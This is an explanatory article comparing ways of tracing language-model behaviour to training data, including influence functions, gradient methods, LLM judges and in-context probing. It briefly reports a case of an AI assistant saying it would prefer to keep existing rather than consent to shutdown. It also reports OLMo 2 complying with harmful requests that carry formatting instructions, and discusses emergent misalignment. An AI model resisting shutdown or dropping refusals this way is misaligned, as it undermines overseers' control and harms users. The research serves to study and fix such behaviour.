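# Tracing language model behaviour to training data: gradient methods compared with prompting and weight inspection

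## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Training data attribution means estimating how much each example in a model's training data contributed to a given behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which unit of training data to trace it to, and how to measure that unit's influence on the behaviour. The unit is usually a single training example, though it can be as small as one token (a word or a piece of a word) or as large as a whole dataset. Developers use attribution to debug models and select better data, and can also use it to find out where a harmful behaviour came from.

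*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared two training stages of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. At the earlier stage, the model refused almost all harmful requests. At the later stage, it still refused most harmful requests on their own, but it complied about 7% of the time when the prompt also contained a harmless formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Xiao and Aranguri measured this on 120 prompts, with 100 sampled responses to each. Nobody had intended to teach the model this behaviour, and safety tests that pose harmful requests without such instructions would probably miss it. The model had trained on 378,341 examples between the two stages, and anyone responsible for it would want to know which of them produced the new behaviour.

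### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next token of a text. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, which depend on the prompt. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text in an example. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss and its gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with the next batch. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights,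 called checkpoints. Xiao and Aranguri compared two checkpoints.

Most of a model's training consists of predicting general text. Fine-tuning follows, on smaller and more specialised data, and two forms of it matter for the OLMo case. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a response, and the model learns to reproduce the response. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example is a prompt with two responses, one marked as preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. OLMo 2 refused after SFT and began to comply after DPO. Each of the 378,341 DPO examples contains a pair of responses, and a pair's effect on the model depends on the contrast between them. For example, if a rude answer is marked as preferred over a polite one, swapping the labels reverses the direction in which the pair pushes the model.

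Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. This reduces the computation needed for both fine-tuning and attribution. Attribution takes less because, as Deng and colleagues note, a method applied only to the LoRA matrices involves far fewer parameters.

Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as code with deliberate security holes, can produce broad harmful behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies the term only if harmful behaviour increases on prompts outside the subject of the fine-tuning and the harmful content of the answers also lies outside that subject. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as uneven across evaluation questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, two models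 with the same overall rate of misaligned answers may also be misaligned in entirely different ways. Anyone tracing misalignment to its source therefore has to decide first which answers count as the behaviour.

There is also some doubt about how much of emergent misalignment comes from the harmful content in the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little corrective training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that quick recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for differences in response length.

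### What changed, and which examples changed it

It is easy to confuse the question of what changed in a model like OLMo 2 with the question of which training examples caused the change. A good answer to the first is a description, which might be that the model now tends to follow formatting instructions even when the request they accompany is harmful. A good answer to the second is a list of preference pairs.

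Answering one question does not answer the other. A correct description of the new behaviour does not identify which rows of the dataset to delete, and someone with a correct list of pairs still has to read them to work out what the model learned. The description can also be harder to get right than it looks. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep internal information about what is harmful while it produces harmful responses. In such a model, the link between recognising harm and refusing has changed, although the model may seem to have lost its sense of what is harmful.

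Reading the training data sometimes reveals what caused a behaviour. However, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning datasets are often unpublished or too large to work with directly. The examples responsible also don't always look harmful, and earlier studies cited in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found safety risks in fine-tuning data that seemed benign.

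### The counterfactual definition

To say that an example "caused" a behaviour, one needs an account of causing. The standard account in this field is counterfactual: an example contributed to a behaviour to the extent that the model would have behaved differently if the example had been absent from training. Let D be the training data, z one example in it, and f a number that measures the behaviour, most often the loss on some output of interest. Train one model on all of D and another on D without z. The contribution of z is then

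*f*(model trained without z) − *f*(model trained on all of D).

Suppose f is the loss on a harmful answer. A positive result means that removing z made the answer less probable, so training on z had made it more probable. A negative result means that training on z had made the answer less probable. A larger absolute value means a stronger effect.

This comparison, called leave-one-out retraining, would take 378,341 additional DPO runs for OLMo 2, one for each pair. Xiao and Aranguri needed a full DPO run to check just one set of examples suspected of causing the behaviour, so they studied one behaviour thoroughly instead of several superficially. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes retraining once per example as infeasible for large language models.

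Even if someone had enough computing power to measure each example's effect by retraining the model without it, the results would be noisy, because training involves chance. For instance, the program shuffles the examples, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Removing one example among hundreds of thousands may well change the model less than the shuffling does. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but multiplies the computation, which was already impractical.

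Scoring examples by deleting them one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If fifty nearly identical pairs all reward the same bad response, deleting one changes little because the other forty-nine teach the model the same thing. Each pair therefore gets a score close to zero, even though the fifty together account for the whole behaviour. One can instead define the contribution of a set. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes as its ideal the change in loss if the whole set had been unavailable for training. Under that definition, the behaviour is correctly attributed to the fifty pairs, but finding the right set is difficult, since the OLMo data contain about 71.6 billion possible sets of just two pairs. Most practical methods avoid this search by scoring examples one at a time and adding up the scores, which can over-count near-duplicates.

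People who have downloaded a finished model and cannot rerun its training have no way to measure how much an example contributed to it. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such users should instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to the example, by training it a little further with and without the example and averaging the difference over several runs. This is a sensible substitute, but sensitivity is not the same as contribution. A model might have absorbed an example so thoroughly that further training on it makes almost no difference, and low sensitivity would then reveal little about where the behaviour came from.

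### Families of methods

Since nobody can run the ideal experiment, practical methods look for cheaper evidence.

Gradient methods estimate the effect of a training example from the direction in which it pushes the weights. They compare the gradient for the example with the gradient for the behaviour. If a small change to the weights that makes the example more probable would also make the behaviour more probable, the example gets a high score. Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, also take into account the curvature of the loss. The computation is heavy because the gradient for a single example can contain billions of entries, but it is no longer prohibitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four graphics processors in *dattri-LLM*.

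Prompt-based methods put training examples in a language model's prompt. An LLM judge scores how likely each example is to cause the behaviour. In the OLMo study, the judge rated the toxicity of both responses in each pair, and Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by the difference. In-context probing measures whether adding an example to a prompt makes a target answer more likely. An LLM judge needs no access to the weights of the model under investigation, but its score reflects how the example reads and doesn't measure how the example affected that model.

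Weight-space methods start from the weight difference, the weights after training minus the weights before it. Goel and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter that, once attached to a fine-tuned model, makes the model describe in plain language how fine-tuning changed it. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. It blends the old and new weights in steps to imitate the unknown path of training, then measures how strongly samples of each kind of text would have pushed the model along that path. This measurement uses gradients, so the method overlaps somewhat with the gradient family. Huang and colleagues have tested it only on BERT and GPT-2, which are small and old by current standards.

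Activation-based methods use the model's internal activations as it processes text. Xiao and Aranguri gave the SFT checkpoint a compliant answer and a refusal to the same prompt, and took the difference between the average activations as a direction representing the behaviour. They then computed the same difference for the two responses in every training pair and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with that direction. Gradient methods and LLM judges can also rank training examples, so all three approaches can be compared directly.

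The table lists what an investigator needs for each kind of method. It extends Wei and colleagues' distinction between being able to rerun the training, having saved checkpoints, and having only the final model. In all three settings, the investigator also has the training data.

| Method | Training data | Final weights | Earlier weights | Ability to retrain | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
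| Leave-one-out retraining | Yes | For comparison | Yes, as a starting point | Yes, once per example | Measured effect of each example |
| Gradient methods | Yes | Usually | For some methods | No, though some train a small LoRA first | Ranked examples |
| LLM judge or in-context probing | Yes | No, if another model does the reading | No | No | Ranked examples |
| Activation-based method of Xiao and Aranguri | Yes | Yes, to produce the new behaviour | Yes | No | Ranked examples |
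| Weight-difference descriptions of Goel and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Not the original run, but thousands of practice fine-tunes | A description of the change |
| Mixture estimates of Huang and colleagues | Only a small labelled sample from the same source | Yes | Yes | Optional short practice runs | An estimate of the data mixture |

### Why the methods are hard to compare

The last column is the most obvious obstacle to comparison. A developer can check a ranked list with a remove-and-retrain test, which means deleting the examples at the top, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour falls. This test doesn't work for a sentence describing the change, because the sentence doesn't identify any examples to delete. Goel and colleagues instead had a language model score each description on a five-point scale for its similarity to a hidden topic they had put into the model under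 study. Huang and colleagues reported the average gap between the estimated and true proportions. A score of four out of five, an error of a few percentage points, and a fall in harmful responses can't be converted to a common scale.

Access requirements also limit the evidence. Comparing methods directly and checking the results by retraining requires a model whose data, checkpoints and training code are all public. Xiao and Aranguri used OLMo because, they say, no other recent and competitive open model family releases all of these. Their results apply most directly to developers who hold their own training data. An outsider who has only two sets of weights cannot run whichever method performs best.

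Methods that return the same kind of list may start from different information. In the OLMo comparison, the gradient and activation methods used 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, each with a harmful and a harmless response. The LLM judge used an instruction to rate toxicity, which did not mention formatting instructions. If the judge does worse, the cause may be its instruction rather than the use of a language model.

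Published benchmarks disagree about whether gradient methods outperform simpler ones. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) collects results in which BM25, a formula that search engines use to match words, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. In *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the ten examples per entity that attribution methods ranked highest suppressed a planted false fact more than removing those chosen by simpler baselines.

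Part of the conflict comes from what the benchmarks count as a correct answer. Some test whether a method predicts the outputs of retrained models. Others test whether it retrieves the documents that state a given fact, which word matching is good at. A document can state a fact and still have made no difference to the model, because a hundred other documents stated it too. Finding that document would improve a method's result on a retrieval benchmark, even though the document's score under the counterfactual definition would be near zero.

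## The case for gradients

During training, an example can change a model only through the gradient that the training program computes from it and uses to update the weights. OLMo 2, for instance, learned from each preference pair only through that pair's gradient. Defenders of gradient methods therefore argue that finding out what an example did to the model requires examining how it changed the weights. The example's wording, its topic and a judge's opinion of it are at best indirect evidence of that change.

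This argument matters most when the training data that causes a behaviour looks nothing like the behaviour. Suppose a model begins to comply with harmful requests because thousands of harmless training pairs rewarded it for obeying formatting instructions. A search for harmful words would find nothing, and someone reading the pairs for signs of harm would probably flag none of them. But if obeying a word limit and answering a harmful request under a word limit depend on the same weights, the gradients for the two will point in similar directions. A gradient method can then give the pairs high scores even if nobody has guessed the connection.

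This argument's premise concerns the gradients computed during training, using the weights at each step, but an investigator usually has only the final weights or a few checkpoints. Later steps can also reverse the effect of an earlier one. The premise therefore supports gradient methods only to the extent that a score the investigator can compute reflects the whole training history.

### Deriving the influence function

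Influence functions go back to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them to language models with 52 billion parameters. They start from a model that has reached the minimum of its training loss and derive how that minimum would move if one example counted slightly more or less.

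1. Write θ for the weights, N for the number of training examples and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training minimises the average loss J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Call the minimum θ*.
2. Give one example z an extra weight ε, so that training now minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The new minimum, θ*(ε), depends on ε. Setting ε = 0 gives back the original model, and setting ε = −1/N cancels z's term in the average, which amounts to deleting z.
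3. At any minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.
4. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The result is H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. Here H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of J. It describes the curvature of the loss: how fast the gradient changes as each weight moves. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
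5. Let f be the number that measures the behaviour. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). (The raised T means that one multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products.)
6. Deleting z means ε = −1/N. The two minus signs cancel, and the predicted change in f is (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

If f is the loss on a test answer, and one drops the constant 1/N because it doesn't affect the ranking, the score is

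∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train).

As in the counterfactual definition, a positive score predicts that deleting the example would make the answer less probable. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) write the formula in this deletion form in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. Grosse and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it, but the score is the same. They measure the log-probability of the answer, which rises when the loss falls, and they consider adding the example instead of deleting it, so the reversals cancel.

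f can also be any other function that changes smoothly with the weights. For example, Concept Influence uses a direction inside the model that represents a concept, instead of a single answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its curvature is H = diag(4, 1), so the average training loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. The gradient of the test answer is (2, 1). Training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a gradient step on A changes only the first weight and a step on B changes only the second.

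Without curvature, each score is the dot product of two gradients. A scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 and B scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, so A ranks first.

To account for curvature, we first divide each entry of the training gradient by the curvature in that direction. A's gradient becomes (0.5, 0) and B's remains (0, 2). A now scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 and B scores 1 × 2 = 2, so B ranks first.

The order flips because the rest of the training data constrain the first weight more than the second. High curvature along the first weight means that the loss over the whole dataset climbs steeply if that weight moves, so deleting A barely shifts it. Curvature along the second weight is much lower, so deleting B shifts that weight further. This difference in movement outweighs the test answer's greater sensitivity to the first weight.

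### Making the computation affordable

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, making it too large to store, let alone invert. Older methods avoided storing it by using an iterative calculation, but this often took thousands of steps and had to start again for every new behaviour.

EK-FAC replaces H with a much smaller approximation. It treats layers as independent, so each has its own block of curvature. Within a layer, it first assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs, which lets the block split into two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block would have a trillion entries, while the two matrices have two million between them. EK-FAC then uses the data to re-estimate the loss's curvature along each direction the two matrices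 define, which adds another million numbers. The fitting takes a lot of compute, but the result can be reused for every later question about the same model.

EK-FAC ignores curvature that links one layer to another. Grosse and colleagues also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters, and left out the attention weights, which move information between tokens.

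Gradient methods also have to compute a gradient for every candidate training example, which for a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In one, they kept only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the behaviour. This loses much of the advantage of gradients, because a filter on shared words discards the causes that only gradients could find, and they acknowledge this bias. In the other, they compressed the gradients of many test answers so that a single pass through the training data could serve them all.

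TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), drops the curvature matrix. A small training step on an example lowers the test loss by roughly the learning rate (the size of the step) times the dot product of the training and test gradients. TracIn adds up this quantity over every step that used the example. Doing so exactly would mean replaying the entire run, so the practical version computes the dot products at a few saved checkpoints, which is less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

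As Pruthi and colleagues argue, TracIn handles near-copies better than deletion does, because each copy gets credit for the steps in which it took part. However, TracIn ignores what happens after each step. In the worked example, A would keep its score of 4 even though the other data pull the first weight back into place.

The main test of TracIn used image classifiers trained on a standard dataset with 10% of the images deliberately mislabelled. TracIn and influence functions were each used to rank the images by how strongly each image influenced its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, against less than half for influence functions. However, both methods used only the last layer of the network, and finding wrong labels is quite different from explaining why a language model complied with a request.

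LESS is also a first-order method, according to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), meaning that it uses gradients but no curvature. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) designed it to pick fine-tuning data that would improve a chosen skill. They first train a LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs (passes through the data) and save a checkpoint after each. At each checkpoint they compute the gradient for a handful of target examples and, for every candidate example, the update that the Adam optimizer would make. Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, rescales each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. They then compress these vectors to 8,192 numbers each with a random projection and compare them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors' directions match, regardless of length.

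The loss on an example is averaged over its tokens, and short responses tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so ranking by a plain dot product puts short examples at the top. Cosine similarity corrects this by ignoring the size of the gradient, but as a result, an example that moved the model a lot can get the same score as one that hardly moved it. LESS also scores examples by the effect they would have on the briefly trained LoRA, which may differ from the effect they had on the model under investigation.

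Xia and colleagues found that training on the 5% of examples that LESS scored highest often beat training on all of roughly 270,000. They also report that LESS selects examples for the reasoning they require, while other methods select by language or topic, although researchers dispute whether gradients respond to content or to format. Good results in data selection show that the chosen examples teach a skill, but not that a high-scoring example caused a model's existing behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri used LESS to look for such causes when they adapted it to preference pairs.

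Influence can also be estimated in the other direction. H is symmetric, so swapping the training gradient and the test gradient in the influence formula doesn't change the result. If an example strongly influenced an answer, then training on the answer should strongly affect the loss on the example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) takes a text the model has generated and makes two altered copies of the model, one with ten gradient steps that make the text more probable and one with ten that make it less probable. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. This method needs only the losses of the training examples, which take much less computation than their gradients.

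Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models in the style of GPT-2. On a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, one gradient step on the ten highest-ranked examples changed the probability of the generated text by 78% on average. The figure was 57% for the word-matching formula BM25 and 9% for random examples. It was also 9% for TrackStar, another gradient method, though Berdoz and colleagues ran it without its query-specific curvature correction. The measure suits their method because it scores examples by the size of the change a gradient step produces. When they checked the results by retraining, deleting their top-ranked examples raised the loss more than deleting those of the rival methods, but the check covered only four generated sentences. The method also ranks examples by the absolute difference in loss, so it cannot separate examples that encouraged a harmful behaviour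 from examples that discouraged it.

### Evidence of abstract influences

Two studies, published two and three years ago, account for much of the appeal of the claim that gradients find training data that causes a behaviour without resembling it.

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of their test cases, an AI assistant is asked whether it consents to being shut down and replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to part from its computer, Hal, and another was about a man close to death in a desert. Both share the reply's theme but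 few of its words. Grosse and colleagues saw the same shift towards abstraction in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

The lists are suggestive, but they are tidier than the raw output. Sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens often seemed irrelevant, and Grosse and colleagues marked the most extreme of these as spurious and usually left them out of their displayed examples. They don't know whether such sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or a real effect. No sequence accounted for a reply by itself. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences contributed between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the test case. The models studied were also smaller than the assistant that wrote the replies, and had not gone through its fine-tuning.

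Another of their findings favours gradients less obviously. A training sequence had almost no influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and the answer. A human reader would say that both orders state the same fact and credit them equally. But if the models learned the fact in one direction only, the gradient results would be more accurate than the reader's judgement.

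Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answer factual questions and simple mathematical ones. They scored the influence of 5 million pretraining documents on each model's answers to 40 questions of each kind. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, they contained it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. The influential documents for the mathematical questions instead described methods. For questions about calculating the slope of a line, documents that gave the procedure in code or equations were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger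 one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, which used different numbers.

Ruis and colleagues tested rival explanations. They repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared, although they attribute some of the original correlation to the formatting of the reasoning steps. They also checked whether answers to the mathematical questions were missing from the sample, and for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions they found documents that contained answers to individual steps but had not ranked in the top 500. They could not rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the 2.5 billion tokens they searched. They never retrained a model without the documents in question, so the finding that procedures drive reasoning remains an inference from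 the scores.

The later paper *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports part of this picture by a different method. It describes models trained first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved the later pretraining. The paper uses "procedural" for data with no subject matter, while Ruis and colleagues meant texts that show how to solve a problem. But the study changed the training data and observed the result, so it is direct evidence that data can improve an ability without resembling the text where the ability appears. The experiment does not show whether an influence function would have picked out that data.

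### What happens when the assumptions fail

The derivation requires the model to be exactly at a minimum of its training loss. Developers stop training a language model before it gets there, to save money and avoid overfitting, so the gradient in step 3 is not zero. Large networks also have many equally good settings of the weights, so H has flat directions and cannot be inverted.

Grosse and colleagues deal with this by replacing H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adding a small constant in every direction, so that the inverse always exists. This changes the meaning of the score, which now approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model towards one example while penalising any movement of the weights or outputs away from their current values. On an 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC predicted this adjustment about as well as the slow iterative method and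 better than plain dot products. This is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates its target well, but it does not show whether the target matches what happened in training. Grosse and colleagues leave that question open, and they expect the method to miss events such as a large-scale reorganisation of the network's internal representations.

Training in stages causes a further problem for influence functions. Bae and colleagues explain that an influence function computed over two stages of data assumes the final weights are optimal for both, although the second stage may have undone part of what the model learned in the first. Their method, Source, divides the run into segments and needs only a few checkpoints (six in their experiments). They report that it predicts the results of retraining better than earlier methods do, especially for models that have not converged or that were trained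 in several stages.

There is some direct evidence that the scores work despite all this. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, deleted the 2,000 that a method ranked highest, and trained again, five times per method. Accuracy on the test questions was 0.57 after random deletion, 0.43 after deletion by gradient dot product and 0.38 after deletion by EK-FAC. When they deleted 1,000 examples, the dot product did as well as EK-FAC. In a similar test on GPT-2, curvature made a larger difference. Ruis and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 was trained for three epochs and the larger model for only one, and curvature matters more as training goes on.

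Wei and colleagues reached a compatible result by starting from the finished model. They derived the gradient scores as approximations to a little further training with and without an example, without assuming that training had reached a minimum. The first-order terms alone give the dot product, while including curvature gives the influence function plus a term that existing methods omit, which accounts for the model's parameters still changing. They then compared the scores with actual further training. First-order methods agreed best at the start, but their agreement declined as training continued. Agreement for the iterative influence functions held steady or improved, but never reached the first-order methods' peak.

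The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose training resumes from the minimum with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example removed. After one step, deleting A has raised the test loss by 0.4 and deleting B by 0.2 (both in units of 1/N), the same two-to-one ratio as the dot products. The first weight soon stops changing because the curvature there is high, but the second continues to change. From the seventh step on, deleting B has the larger effect, and the effects eventually settle at the influence scores, 1 for A and 2 for B. Which ranking is correct therefore depends on how long training continues.

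Influence functions end up exactly right in this idealised case, but they did not come close to that in the experiments. The experiments were also small. Most used tabular data, and the only language model was BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. On that task and on image classification, all the methods agreed poorly with further training, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods arguably did not resemble it at all.

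Methods that follow the training run step by step don't need the loss to have reached a minimum, but they have other errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured these errors by repeating a run with one example left out of one update and comparing the true change in test loss with the predicted change. They found that the largest mistake in how existing formulas describe the run is assuming plain gradient descent, when nearly all current models train with AdamW, a version of Adam. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true effects for a standard formula and for their corrected one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

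| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction improves the predictions in every case, but they remain weak for Llama at the higher learning rate. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, because small mistakes at each step accumulate. An investigator can't lower the learning rate of a finished run, and examples from early in the run get the least reliable scores. The formula in these tests, unlike TracIn, also tracks how later steps alter an example's effect, so the figures don't measure TracIn itself. But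 TracIn has the same mismatch, at least in its usual form. LESS accounts for Adam, though it uses a record of past gradients from its warm-up run.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and uncertain convergence, but raise a more basic objection that a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. The retraining results of Ruis and colleagues show that the two are sometimes linked, since deleting influential examples lowered the accuracy of the answers their model wrote. But an influence score only predicts a change in the loss on a fixed answer. Training can make a harmful answer somewhat more probable and still leave it so improbable that the model never writes it. A perfectly accurate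 influence score would then point to examples that made no difference to anyone using the model.

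## The case for asking a language model to read the data

An influence score does not explain why a training example is linked to a model's answer. If a preference pair about bread recipes ranks first for a harmful answer, an investigator has to trust the method or read the pair and guess at the connection. *Under the Influence* reports that the highest-scoring examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property under investigation. An example may also score highly because it shares another feature with the query that tends to occur alongside that property.

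A language model can give a reason along with a score. Given a training example and a description of a behaviour, a capable model can often work out what the example would teach, even when the two share no words. A person can then check the stated reason against the text. For example, if the reason is that a response obeys a word limit while answering a dangerous request, the person can check whether the request is dangerous and whether the response obeys the limit. This method does not require the weights or gradients of the model under investigation, so an outside auditor who has only the training data can use it.

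The argument is good, but confirming that a reason fits the text does not show that the example changed the model. Suppose two models train on the same pair, and one already behaved the way the pair rewards. The pair will change the other model much more, but anyone who reads only the pair has to give it the same score for both.

Investigators can use language models in three ways. Two of these, LLM judges and in-context probing, go through the training data one example at a time. In the third, self-description, investigators ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned to do and don't examine the training data.

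### Scoring examples against a rubric

To use an LLM judge, the investigator writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and defines each score. The judge receives the rubric and one training example, and returns a score, often with a short reason. A program repeats this for the whole dataset and sorts the results.

*LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method of the same name, includes a rubric of this kind, but the judge grades the method's results instead of searching the data. For each of 1,000 queries, the judge compared the top training example found by LoRIF with the one found by a rival method. It scored each example's relevance to the query from 1 to 5 and briefly explained any difference. The paper warns that the judge may have systematic preferences. A relevance rubric would also be poor at finding hidden causes, since it gives high scores to examples that resemble the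 behaviour.

The investigator therefore needs some idea of the cause before writing the rubric. A toxicity rubric like the one in the OLMo study would miss harmless pairs about word limits. A rubric about putting format ahead of everything else would catch them, but the investigator would have to think of it first. Gradient methods need only examples of the behaviour. An investigator could also give those examples to the judge and ask which training data might lead to them, but then the judge would have to guess the cause.

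### In-context probing

Take a test prompt x, a target answer y and a training example z. The zero-shot score is log p(y | x), the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer given the prompt alone. The one-shot score is log p(y | z, x), the same quantity with z placed before the prompt as a demonstration. If the one-shot score is higher, z helped. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, score each example by the share of test prompts on which it helps:

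ICP(z) = (number of test prompts with log p(y | z, x) > log p(y | x)) / (number of test prompts).

An example that helps on 83 of 100 prompts scores 0.83. The size of the help doesn't affect the score, so raising an answer's probability from 20% to 21% counts as much as raising it from 20% to 90%. To trace a harmful behaviour, one would use harmful answers as the targets.

Probing takes little compute. Jiao and colleagues scored the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, in 10 GPU hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 90 for gradient dot products. Probing can also run through an API, provided the API reports the probability of a given answer.

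The theoretical case for probing, which concerns the model's attention layers, is that an example in the prompt acts like one step of training on that example.

1. In an attention layer, each token in the prompt supplies two vectors, a key k and a value v. The token that the model is currently processing supplies a query q. In a simplified version called linear attention, each prompt token adds its value to the output, multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query.
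2. That contribution is the same as a matrix applied to q, where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix is vᵢkⱼ.
3. Add up these matrices for the tokens of x and call the total W. Do the same for the tokens of z and call the total ΔW. The output is (W + ΔW)q, so putting z in the prompt has the same effect as adding ΔW to a weight matrix.
4. A gradient step on an ordinary linear layer also adds a matrix of products. Its entries are eᵢaⱼ, where a is the layer's input and e is proportional to the error signal at its output.
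5. Jiao and colleagues therefore take up the hypothesis that z in the prompt changes the probability of y much as one gradient step on z would.
6. By the approximation behind TracIn, the dot product of the two gradients predicts the effect of that step. Probing should then rank examples in much the same order as gradient dot products do.

The weak point is step 5. The first four steps show that the two changes have the same form, but they give no reason for the values v to match the error signals that training would produce. Real models also use a nonlinear form of attention and have other layers, which the argument mostly leaves out. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a finding that replacing the example labels in a prompt with random ones does not make the model's answers dramatically worse. If prompting worked like training, one would expect random labels to do more harm.

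### Where the prompt and the gradient step part ways

Jiao and colleagues tested the hypothesis by computing three scores for each training example: the probing score, the measured effect of one gradient step on the example, and the gradient dot product. The test prompts always came from Alpaca, while the training examples came from Alpaca or three other kinds of text. The table gives rank correlations for two models, Pythia-1b first and Llama-3.2-3B second.

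| Training examples | Probing and dot product | Probing and one gradient step | One gradient step and dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 0.73 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.57 |
| Questions without a source text | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Questions about a source text | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.26 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Ordinary pretraining text | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

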